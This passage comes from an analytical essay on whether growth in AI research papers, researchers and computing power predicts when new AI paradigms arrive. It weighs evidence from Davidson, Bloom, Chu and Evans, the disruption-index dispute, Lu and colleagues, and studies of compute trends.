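| 3% | AI publications in the decade to 2019, OECD | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | All American research | 4.2% |
| 11% | Peer-reviewed AI papers, AI Index 2019 | 7.9% |
| 21% | Attendance at the largest AI conferences, 2011–2018 | 11% |

Nearly doubling the growth rate, from 11% to 21%, adds only three percentage points to Davidson's estimate because he assumed the same rate for every year since 1956. Faster growth therefore means more attempts by 2036 but also more failed attempts already. His formula can't give more than 20%, however fast the assumed growth. Even if research had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and by 21% since, the formula would give between 11% and 12%, because total researcher-years would take time to catch up with the faster annual growth.

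The choice of a typical field matters about as much as the paper count. When Davidson used 8.6% instead of 4.3% for a typical field's growth, his estimate fell from 8% to 5.1%. A version that counted the computing power used to train the largest AI systems gave 15%. Averaging over all three kinds of trial, he settled on a central estimate of 8%, which he calculated would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

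### Disputes over the evidence

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on their definition of an idea, under which a steady flow of ideas raises technology at a constant percentage rate. An OECD book illustrates the disagreement with corn. If a field yields 100 bushels an acre and scientists add 1.5 bushels every year, the yield grows by 1.5% in the first year, but by only 1% a year once it reaches 150 bushels. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity, but others would say that the scientists are doing as well as ever.

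What's New Under the Sun gives two replies. First, researchers' tools and knowledge improve as the economy grows, so in standard growth models a fixed number of researchers should be able to sustain percentage growth. Second, people care about percentage growth because they have come to expect it, as with computers that keep doubling in speed.

The second reply doesn't help a forecaster of paradigms, since nobody expects the number of paradigms to grow by a fixed percentage every year. The forecaster has to decide whether a field gets closer to its next paradigm through absolute gains, such as 1.5 bushels, or percentage gains, such as 1%. If equal absolute gains are equally likely to lead to a new paradigm, and each researcher keeps adding the same amount, the proportional model is right. Bloom and colleagues' data can't settle this, because they show how fast technologies improved, not how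 often new approaches appeared.

A related complaint is that researchers pursue goals that the case studies don't measure. A scientist who makes corn resist drought may not raise its yield in an ordinary year. What's New Under the Sun accepts the point but doubts that it explains enough of the measured fall in productivity. Research effort on corn rose between sixfold and 20-fold, so for productivity to have stayed constant, the share of effort devoted to yields would need to have fallen by 83% to 95%.

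Fort and colleagues offered more direct evidence in a 2025 paper, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. According to an essay in Asterisk magazine, they used American census and patent records to count inventions instead of inferring them from growth. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, although the figures vary too much for Fort and colleagues to be sure of the rise. They also counted breakthrough patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The essay attributes slow economic growth to markets becoming worse at rewarding the best firms.

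Breakthrough patents are closer to new paradigms than transistor counts are, and if breakthroughs per dollar had stayed constant, that would favour the proportional model. But the measure has weaknesses. A patent scores highly when many later ones resemble it, so a modest invention can count as a breakthrough if enough people imitate it. Erdil and colleagues also warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. And companies tend to patent things they can sell, whereas a new way of doing AI often appears first as a paper that anyone can use.

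Another explanation is that researchers have spread across more products. Several growth theorists argued in the late 1990s that a bigger economy has more products, so the number of researchers working on each one, and their productivity, may stay about the same. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies partly to test this, and found falling productivity there too. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an online essay that compares the two kinds of theory, attributes most of the long decline in progress per unit of effort to technology becoming harder to advance. Another essay, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, disagrees.

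*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that these measures don't rise and fall together. That makes it hard to claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find. The claim is much better supported for sustained percentage growth in particular technologies than for new approaches.

### Does progress within a paradigm say anything about the next one?

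Recent progress in AI software might seem to contradict this view. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, so that better software meant more research effort. Progress would then speed up if r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort, were above 1. Forethought estimates that r is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

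Much of its evidence concerns efficiency, the amount of computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running language models fell faster. Forethought settles on an efficiency doubling time of about six months. By comparison, monthly preprints, the fastest-growing paper count, take about 23 months to double.

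But an r above 1 doesn't contradict Jones, who required only that φ be below 1. Moore's law shows how both can be true. The table compares how fast three technologies improved with how fast research on them grew.

| Technology | Doubling time of the technology | Doubling time of research effort | Doublings of technology per doubling of effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 10 years | 5 | Bloom and colleagues; Asterisk |
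| Training efficiency in image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 6.6 years | 5 | Forethought; Open Philanthropy |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 47 years | 9 to 16 years | 0.2 to 0.3 | Asterisk |

If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, φ is about 0.8 for both chips and image recognition and between about −2 and −4 for crops. Each doubling of effort brought chip designers five doublings of density, but they still needed 18 times as many people to keep the pace constant. The logarithmic model fits all three technologies, which differ in how much progress each doubling of effort brings.

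The figure for image recognition is based on Davidson's 11% growth in AI papers. The number of people working on image recognition alone may have grown faster, which would lower the ratio. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures of effort often grow faster than broad ones when a field is new. They also note that some of the progress may have come from researchers having more computing power for experiments.

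More importantly, forecasters may not be able to learn anything about paradigms from gains in efficiency. Forethought's definition of software includes new paradigms, such as deep learning, along with small adjustments to existing systems. But its main measurements compare how efficiently systems do much the same thing. Forethought thinks that new capabilities have probably contributed more than efficiency to the usefulness of AI, and it doesn't know how to measure them. One of its examples is training a language model on human feedback so that it acts as a helpful assistant instead of imitating text from the internet, but even that was an advance within the paradigm of large language models.

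Forethought uses a study of algorithms in general, most of which have nothing to do with AI, as a rough guide to progress in an unfamiliar paradigm. Over several decades, on problems with very large amounts of data, close to half of the classes of algorithm hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. So a field might find a new paradigm and then make little progress with it. These figures don't measure how long it takes to find one.

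Chess programs provide a rare case in which a change of approach shows up in an efficiency record. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Its developers made many small improvements that gradually reduced the computing power it needed to play at a given strength. In 2020 its efficiency jumped when they added methods based on neural networks. Erdil and colleagues had to treat such jumps separately from the gradual trend, because a formula for steady progress doesn't produce them. A trend fitted to Stockfish's record up to 2019 could have predicted the small improvements fairly well, but would have given no basis for predicting when the jump would come. With one large jump in 11 years, the record can't show whether more research makes jumps more frequent.

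## The view that crowded fields renew themselves more slowly

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that extra papers can do harm. They think that once a field publishes enough papers, each new one makes it slightly harder for researchers to notice and take up an idea that would change the field's direction, so the field keeps growing while its central ideas stay the same. In the proportional and logarithmic models, by contrast, an extra paper may achieve nothing but can't do harm.

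They proposed two causes. One is overload. In a small field, a researcher can read most new papers and judge each on its merits. Nobody can do that in a field with tens of thousands of papers a year, so readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones. Reviewers are less likely to accept a paper that fits no familiar category, and fewer people read or cite it if it is published. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of something well known and avoid ideas they can't present that way.

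The other cause is competition among new ideas. A new idea usually spreads gradually, as people read it, cite it and so lead others to it, and if too many rivals arrive in the meantime, none of them spreads far. Chu and Evans explain this with a model from physics. If you drop sand on a pile one grain at a time, letting the pile settle before each drop, it eventually reaches a state in which a single grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile. If you pour the sand quickly, many small slides start at once and interfere with each other, and no grain can affect more than the sand near it. The grains stand for papers, and the avalanche across the whole pile stands for a new paradigm.

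Either cause would lower k, the chance that a paper starts a new paradigm, as the number of papers rises. If k halves whenever the yearly number of papers doubles, the field finds paradigms at a constant rate, as the logarithmic model also predicts for a field growing exponentially. Growth delays the next paradigm only if k falls faster than that.

### What happens to citations as a field grows

Chu and Evans tested their theory on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. The papers came from Web of Science, a database that sorts research into 241 subjects. AI is one of the ten largest.

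For each subject, the study compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with the next year's, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000, so the most-cited papers in a bigger field tend to keep their places from year to year.

In larger fields, citations were also more concentrated in a small share of papers. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations and the bottom half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half a little over 20%. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while annual citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a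 year.

The papers that became famous also did so faster in larger fields. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1% most cited in their field, the typical one took nine years if the field published 1,000 papers that year, and less than a year if it published 100,000. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that ideas in a big field become famous either at once or not at all, rather than winning people over gradually.

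Finally, Chu and Evans used the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the works it built on. A positive score means more later papers cite the work alone than cite it together with its sources. The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates of the share of papers with a positive score and the share with a score in the top 5% of all papers, along with the number of papers each share implies.

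| Papers per year in the subject | Positive score | Number of papers | Top 5% score | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of highly disruptive papers falls steeply as a field grows, but their number still rises. A field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. That is far fewer than the proportional model predicts, but it doesn't mean that growth delays breakthroughs. The gain does shrink, since going from 1,000 papers to 10,000 multiplies the highly disruptive ones by four, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies them by only 1.7.

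The list of the top 50 papers is better evidence for crowding because its length is fixed. A field also has room for only a few paradigms at a time, so the relevant measure is how often a new one replaces an old one. If papers were equal draws from one pool of ideas and the literature grew at a steady rate, the top 50 would change as fast in a big field as in a small one. Chu and Evans found that it changes more slowly in a big field, which neither the proportional nor the logarithmic model predicts.

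But some of that stability is probably statistical. A paper that would normally get 20 citations a year will often get 16 or 24 by luck, which is enough to move it many places in a list of similar papers, while one that would normally get 2,000 will vary by only about 2%. The leading papers in big fields have more citations, so their order would be more stable even if researchers chose what to cite in the same way in fields of every size. This objection doesn't apply to the growing share of citations that go to the top 1%.

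### Is it size or age?

Fields usually get older as they get bigger, so age, rather than size, could be the cause of slower renewal. A young field may explore many directions, settle on a good one and then grow because it is good. In that case, settling on a set of central papers would cause the growth rather than result from it. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, say they can't rule this out directly, but they doubt that one set of papers could be the best basis for a field's research for many decades.

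They tried to separate the effect of size from that of ageing by comparing each subject with itself in different years. Publishing ten times as many papers raised the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. Size still had an effect after they allowed for changes common to all subjects in a given year.

This effect is much smaller than the one in the headline figures, where the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.74, or about 0.25 for each tenfold increase in papers. The more careful comparison removes almost two-thirds of that rise. A field that doubles every 8.2 years, as AI publications did in Stanford's index, takes about 27 years to grow tenfold. Over that time, size would add 0.09 to the correlation and age about 0.16. If a field doubled every 23 months, as Krenn's preprint count did, it would grow tenfold in a little over six years, and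 size would matter more than age.

In another test, Chu and Evans found that even established authors in electrical engineering concentrated more on famous papers as the field grew. When the field published ten times as many papers, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The field's current size had a far larger effect than its size when the author started. This supports the idea of overload, because if people simply kept the citing habits they had learned as students, only newcomers to a big field would concentrate on the famous papers.

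It is less clear that an unchanging list of famous papers means an unchanging set of ideas. A 1976 paper describing a method for measuring protein has been the most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. Biologists cite the paper because they use the method, whatever they are studying. Chu and Evans also acknowledge that progress may now happen in specialities too small for their data to separate.

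If crowding is real, producing papers faster would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, write that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by available measures, was constant or slowing. They suspect overproduction is part of the reason. They compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

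### The dispute over the disruption index

Two of Chu and Evans's six predictions concern disruption, and the index has since become the subject of a long argument. To score a paper, you look at everything published in the next few years, usually five, and count three groups of later papers:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, the score is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2. The score would be 1 if all these later papers cited the paper without its references, as if it had made the earlier work irrelevant, and −1 if they all cited it together with at least one of its references.

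Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated disruptiveness scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found a long decline in the average. An earlier version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reported that the decline was steepest in the first decades and that patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

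A falling average doesn't necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the subject, most of which found a decline. The team, which includes all three researchers from the 2023 study, looked for studies that cited that paper or three related ones. In one of the 105 studies, which covers 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science has been producing about the same number of breakthroughs a year from a rapidly growing number of papers. The logarithmic model predicts this without assuming that crowding reduces the total.

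The results for AI are mixed. Wu and colleagues list a 2024 study led by Xuli Tang that found AI papers becoming more disruptive after 2014, and a 2026 study of AI patents that found a decline in nearly every category over two decades. Young fields may be an exception to the general trend, as Wu and colleagues suggest. This would matter to forecasters because AI papers multiplied over the same period.

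The index can also miss a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it does not count AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Researchers who use a new method often still cite older methods and earlier work on the same problem, which lowers the new method's score.

### Do longer reference lists cause the decline?

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the average disruption score would fall even if researchers were as inventive as ever, because reference lists are now much longer. In *Nature*, the average list grew from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020. A paper with more references is more likely to include a famous one, which thousands of later papers will cite for unrelated reasons, and those papers all count towards R. If R in the example above rises from 120 to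 720, the score falls from 0.2 to 0.05, even though the people who cite the paper treat it exactly as before.

Petersen and colleagues simulated a growing citation network to test this. When papers and reference lists grew at realistic rates, the average score fell about as much as in the 2023 study. When they stopped the lists from growing partway through the simulation, the decline reversed.

Petersen and colleagues also used a natural experiment. From 2011, the journal *PNAS* published some articles in a longer, online-only format. These averaged 57 references instead of 41, but were similar in citations and team size. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for all of the difference. Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After they adjusted for reference lists, citations and team size, the trend over time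 was too small to matter.

Wu and colleagues reply that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline, and that Petersen and colleagues may have removed some of the most disruptive work by leaving out papers with fewer than ten references. The first point is fair, but it limits what forecasters can learn about AI from the decline, because all the paradigms of the deep learning era came after 1995.

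A large R can't change the share of papers with a positive score in Chu and Evans's figures, because that share depends only on whether F is bigger than B. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but they warn that B also grows as authors cite themselves more and follow links from one paper to its sources. A longer reference list also gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which raises B. The fall from 49% to 13% is therefore more reliable than the fall in top scores, though growth in B could still account for some of it.

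### Do database errors cause the decline?

A paper with no references has no B or R, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with this score in the 2023 study's data. A fault in the plotting software had left them off a chart of the scores, but the analysis included them. In a comparable open database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references, and such papers were more common in early years. When Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of them, 93 had references that the database had missed. Without the scores of 1, almost all of the decline in papers' scores disappeared, and the decline in patents' scores shrank considerably.

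Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, conceded the plotting fault but stood by their conclusion. They ran their critics' statistical model, which allows for papers without references, on the original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also found that a fifth of the works they could identify in the critics' database were not research. The database included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, none of which would normally have references.

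*Nature* published the critique and the reply in August 2026. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost the entire decline disappears after correction. But the published title says only that errors in the data "can partially drive" it.

Neither side's best argument is decisive. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the source of the original result, and Web of Science had the references for 45 of them. The errors in the open database are therefore weak evidence about the original data. However, removing under 5% of the Web of Science papers was enough to flatten the trend. This test is inconclusive because Holst and colleagues had to choose those papers by their scores, and removing the highest scorers would hide a real decline in high scores as well as a false one.

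Park and colleagues' other main result is a fall of 15.5 percentile points in the open database after they excluded papers without references. Petersen and colleagues had already objected to using percentiles this way, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper past a large share of the others.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that several definitions of the index are equally defensible, and that nobody knows which citations reflect a real intellectual debt. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) corrects for gaps in patent records and reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

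Forecasts depend heavily on which side is right. If the decline is real, the number of highly disruptive papers per year has stayed roughly the same, and the logarithmic model is about right. If the decline is an artefact and the true share has been constant, that number has grown as fast as the total number of papers, as in the proportional model. The measured share has been roughly constant since 1995, but mostly because the measurements are too noisy and too close to zero to show anything else. I would not choose a model of discovery based on this index.

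### Following the fashion in computer science

James Evans returned to the subject in October 2026 with a team that studied computer science itself. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) begin by criticizing growth models like Jones's, in which ideas may get harder to find but researchers affect this only through their number. Lu and colleagues think it also matters what researchers pay attention to. If new paradigms combine older ideas, a field in which everyone adopts the winning approach may use up the variety that the next paradigm needs.

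They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each paper, they picked the ten words that most distinguished its abstract from others of the same year, and measured how unequally papers were spread across these words. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every word is equally popular and approaches 1 if a few words account for nearly all the papers. It stayed at about 0.26 for 27 years, even after deep learning took off in 2012. After 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, it rose to 0.33. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

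The long flat period is good evidence that the later rise isn't just a side effect of having more papers, since the literature was growing then too. But the measure covers all of computer science, and AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. That growth makes AI's vocabulary more common overall, even if AI researchers are as varied as before. Using language models to write abstracts may also have made them more alike, though that can't explain a rise that began in 2017.

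Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. For each year, they labelled each author as working on AI, systems or theory, based on the topic of most of the author's papers. Authors changed label 918,862 times, and 54% of those changes were moves into AI.

If as many people left AI as joined it, and nobody moved between systems and theory, exactly half of all moves would be into AI. The actual figure means that at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it over 36 years. Lu and colleagues found a net gain in every one of those years, so AI did attract people steadily. But its pull was much weaker than "over half" suggests, and the total doesn't show that the pull became stronger after the Transformer.

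Researchers who switch to AI are also typically established, rather than beginners following a trend. Lu and colleagues found that researchers at about the 82nd percentile for publication record were the most likely to move into AI. They describe these people as mid-career, but by their definition of academic age, the chance of moving peaks almost 32 years after a researcher's first paper. Researchers who had spent longer in their current area were less likely to leave it.

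The three labels are too broad to detect the fashions that matter most for new paradigms. A researcher who gives up a rival approach to AI and starts working on language models is labelled "AI" before and after. The conference keywords that Khanbayov and Kurban collected are more useful. By that measure, language models went from a minor topic to about 19% of accepted papers in three years. This is a problem for the simplest version of the crowding theory, because a field with thousands of papers a year noticed a new approach and moved to it quickly. Crowding may do more to stop people from working on anything else after a success than to stop a field from recognising the success.

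Reviewers may be finding papers harder to judge, as the overload theory would predict. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 peer reviews and found that reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Some of the fall may reflect different customs at different conferences, because the reviews up to 2020 came only from ICLR and most of the other conferences joined the data in 2023 or later.

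They also simulated a policy that several conferences have adopted, under which authors who submit more papers must review more. In the simulation, five of 100 scientists submit ten times as many papers as the rest, and reviewers prefer papers close to their own interests. When the number of reviews depended strongly on the number of submissions, the accepted papers clustered around the interests of the five. This result follows largely from the assumptions, since the simulated reviewers are set to weigh their own taste far more than quality. Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration of what could happen, not a forecast.

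### Do new nouns measure new ideas?

Lu and colleagues' most important claim is that the burst of new ideas after a breakthrough fades. To test it, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is "born" in the first year it becomes established, and it "dies" after three years in which it is not established. They found that the share of newborn nouns jumped and then faded after both AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and the Transformer. AI gained more new nouns from each wave than the rest of computer science did.

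They also counted the nouns still in use. This total grew quickly after each breakthrough and then levelled off. Near the end of each period it dropped below the ceiling implied by their fitted curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. They think it has already begun to bend downward in the period of large language models, but say this last result needs more years of data.

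Counting words is a reasonable way to look for new ideas, since people often need a new name for a new thing. Park and colleagues had used the diversity of words as a check on the disruption index for the same reason. But many important ideas in AI reuse old words. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before they described parts of a language model. "COVID" would also count as a new idea in computer science in 2020, and so would the name of any popular product or dataset. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns. Counting phrases helps with some of these cases, but not when a new idea reuses an old phrase or when a new name doesn't stand for a new idea.

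The number of papers also affects the count. A noun must appear in at least ten papers a year to be established, however many papers the field publishes. A noun used in one of every 20,000 papers would pass in a field with 200,000 papers a year and fail in a field with 100,000. A breakthrough that attracts many more papers would therefore raise the count of "ideas" even if each paper were no more original than before.

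The last two years of the data have a more serious problem. A noun counts as established in a given year only if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. Lu and colleagues' data end in December 2025, so no noun can meet this condition for 2025. A noun can meet it for 2024 only if the database had already indexed at least ten papers from 2025 that use it. New nouns tend to be rare, so they are the most likely to narrowly miss the threshold.

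Applied as written, the rule would therefore reduce births in the latest years regardless of what researchers were doing. It would also create false deaths, because if no noun can be established in 2025, one that was absent in 2023 and 2024 would count as dead by 2025 even if hundreds of papers used it that year. Fewer births and more deaths would make the total number of nouns in use bend downward at the end.

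This can't explain the drop after AlexNet, which comes in the middle of the data. But it could explain the downturn in the large language model period and exaggerate the one after the Transformer. The claim that each breakthrough exhausts itself faster than the last depends on comparing these later drops with the first. The effect may be small, since Lu and colleagues applied the same rule to structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins, and found new nouns increasing from 2024. A direct test would be to repeat the analysis using only the data up to 2016 and see whether the curve also bends downward near that cutoff.

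The fitted ceilings are also weak evidence. Lu and colleagues fitted a separate curve with six adjustable numbers to each period, but the period from 2012 to 2017 contains only six yearly totals. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as data points can pass close to almost any set of totals, so a good fit doesn't show that the field had a ceiling or fell below it.

### Is convergence just normal science?

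Even if the narrowing is real, Kuhn would have expected it in any period of normal science. Lu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that convergence can be efficient. They reply that a field can exploit its current paradigm and still keep the variety it needs for the next one, and that AI is failing to do so.

Proponents of this view have little evidence that crowding slows a field's later renewal. They would need to show that fields that narrowed more took longer to find their next paradigm. They list only three breakthroughs, AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models, and the gaps between them don't obviously get longer. They also say that nobody can yet identify the start of the next cycle in advance.

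Structural biology, their second example, only partly supports this view. New nouns increased as cryo-electron microscopy, a method that takes images of frozen molecules, spread. They had begun to decline by late 2015, just as the method was winning wide recognition. A second, smaller increase began in late 2018 with AlphaFold. This resembles the pattern in computer science. But the second breakthrough came largely from AI, so a field that had used up its own ideas could still get a new paradigm from elsewhere. Lu and colleagues also found that the number of nouns in use grew much more strongly than the number of new ones, probably because AlphaFold led researchers back to problems they had nearly abandoned.

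A noun can come back into use because the old papers are still there. Approaches to AI can come back for the same reason, as the late success of neural networks shows. Losing the people who know how to work on an approach can be more permanent. Lu and colleagues compare this with what happened in Tasmania, where people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and warm clothing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Some theorists attribute those losses to having too few people to learn from.

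The danger for AI would then be that too few people keep working on unfashionable approaches. A rising Gini coefficient doesn't show that this is happening, because it measures shares, and a small share of a fast-growing field can still be many people. In 2025, the five leading conferences accepted about 16,000 papers without "language model" among their keywords, more than all the papers they accepted in 2024. Some of the 16,000 surely use language models anyway, but by this rough measure, the amount of work outside the dominant paradigm has grown while its share has shrunk.

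## The view that papers are the wrong thing to count

The proportional model, the logarithmic model and the crowding theory all treat the literature as the source of new paradigms. Others think that ideas are rarely what is missing, and that a new approach usually has to wait until someone has enough computing power to make it work and is willing to use it. If they are right, papers can accumulate for decades without bringing a new paradigm any closer, and a new paradigm can arrive in a year when the paper count barely changes.

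### Old ideas and new chips

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postal codes. This kind of network slides the same small pattern detectors across every part of an image, and theirs had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet, built in 2012, was the same kind of network with about 60 million. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They wrote that faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results further.

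Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 important systems. Before deep learning, the computing power used to train them doubled about every 20 months, a roughly 6,000-fold rise between 1989 and 2010. Researchers in 1990 could not have trained a huge convolutional network, however many papers they wrote about the idea.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need to multiply large tables of numbers, and graphics cards happened to be good at that. In one of her examples, a 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two ordinary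 cores and four graphics cards. Chip makers have since designed their products around today's networks, so an idea that needs a different kind of calculation runs slowly and looks worse than it is. Under this theory, k depends on whether a paper's idea happens to fit the available chips. This is hard to test, because nobody knows how good the losing ideas would have been on hardware that suited them.

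AlexNet also needed more than hardware. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used a newer type of artificial neuron that sped up training, and a new technique called dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. ImageNet, their source of photographs, had existed only since 2009. Epoch AI dates the start of deep learning to about 2010, because some networks before AlexNet already had its main features. So recent research contributed, even though the central idea was more than twenty years old.

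If ideas can't work until there is enough computing power, the rate of discovery depends on how much power the good ones need. If as many good ideas need between one and two units as need between 1,000 and 2,000, each doubling of computing power makes the same number of new ideas workable. This is the logarithmic model with computing power in place of papers. Epoch AI found that training compute began doubling about every six months between 2010 and 2012, so under this assumption ideas would have become workable 3.3 times as often as before, regardless of the number of papers. For the largest systems, which companies build, the doubling time after about 2015 was closer to ten months, so ideas would have become workable only twice as often.

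### How much research depends on computing power

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure this dependence. They started from an equation like Jones's, with an extra term for capital, which in deep learning mostly means computing power:

dA/dt = δ × K^β × L^λ × A^φ

K is the amount of capital and β is how strongly progress responds to it. If β is 0.3, doubling the computing power speeds up progress by 23% with the same number of researchers. A study of 151 deep learning models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 estimated that a firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. American universities spend only about 4% of their research money on equipment and software.

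This matters for paper counts because computing power has grown much faster than papers. Accepted papers at the five leading conferences doubled every 2.7 years. If computing power doubled every six months and progress responded equally strongly to both, computing power would account for more than 80% of the growth in the combined input, and a forecaster who counted only papers would miss most of that growth. But the 151 models all belong to one paradigm and perform two image-recognition tasks, so the estimate shows how much computing power helps researchers improve deep learning, not how much they would need to find a replacement.

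Ideas that work only at large scale provide more direct evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements to AI algorithms bring little or no benefit in a small training run and a lot in a large one. He uses made-up numbers to illustrate this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times as large. A university group could test such an idea, find that it barely helps, and publish a result that is correct at that scale but misleading about the idea's value at larger ones. The paper would count as an attempt even though the idea had not been tested at a large enough scale. Davidson was writing about whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, and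 he thinks the problem slows that down only slightly if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released information in December 2026 that seems to weaken the case for computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains probably came from reinforcement learning, which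 happens later in training.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the 10^26 figure, which covers training a model but not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI's figures also cover only final training runs, since researchers rarely publish the rest. A laboratory could use a great deal of computing power on experiments to work out how to train a modest model. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case for forecasting from the size of training runs, but it doesn't much help the case for counting papers either, because Anthropic keeps many of the algorithms behind Claude secret.

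### Research that stays inside companies

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 the company released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't explain the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

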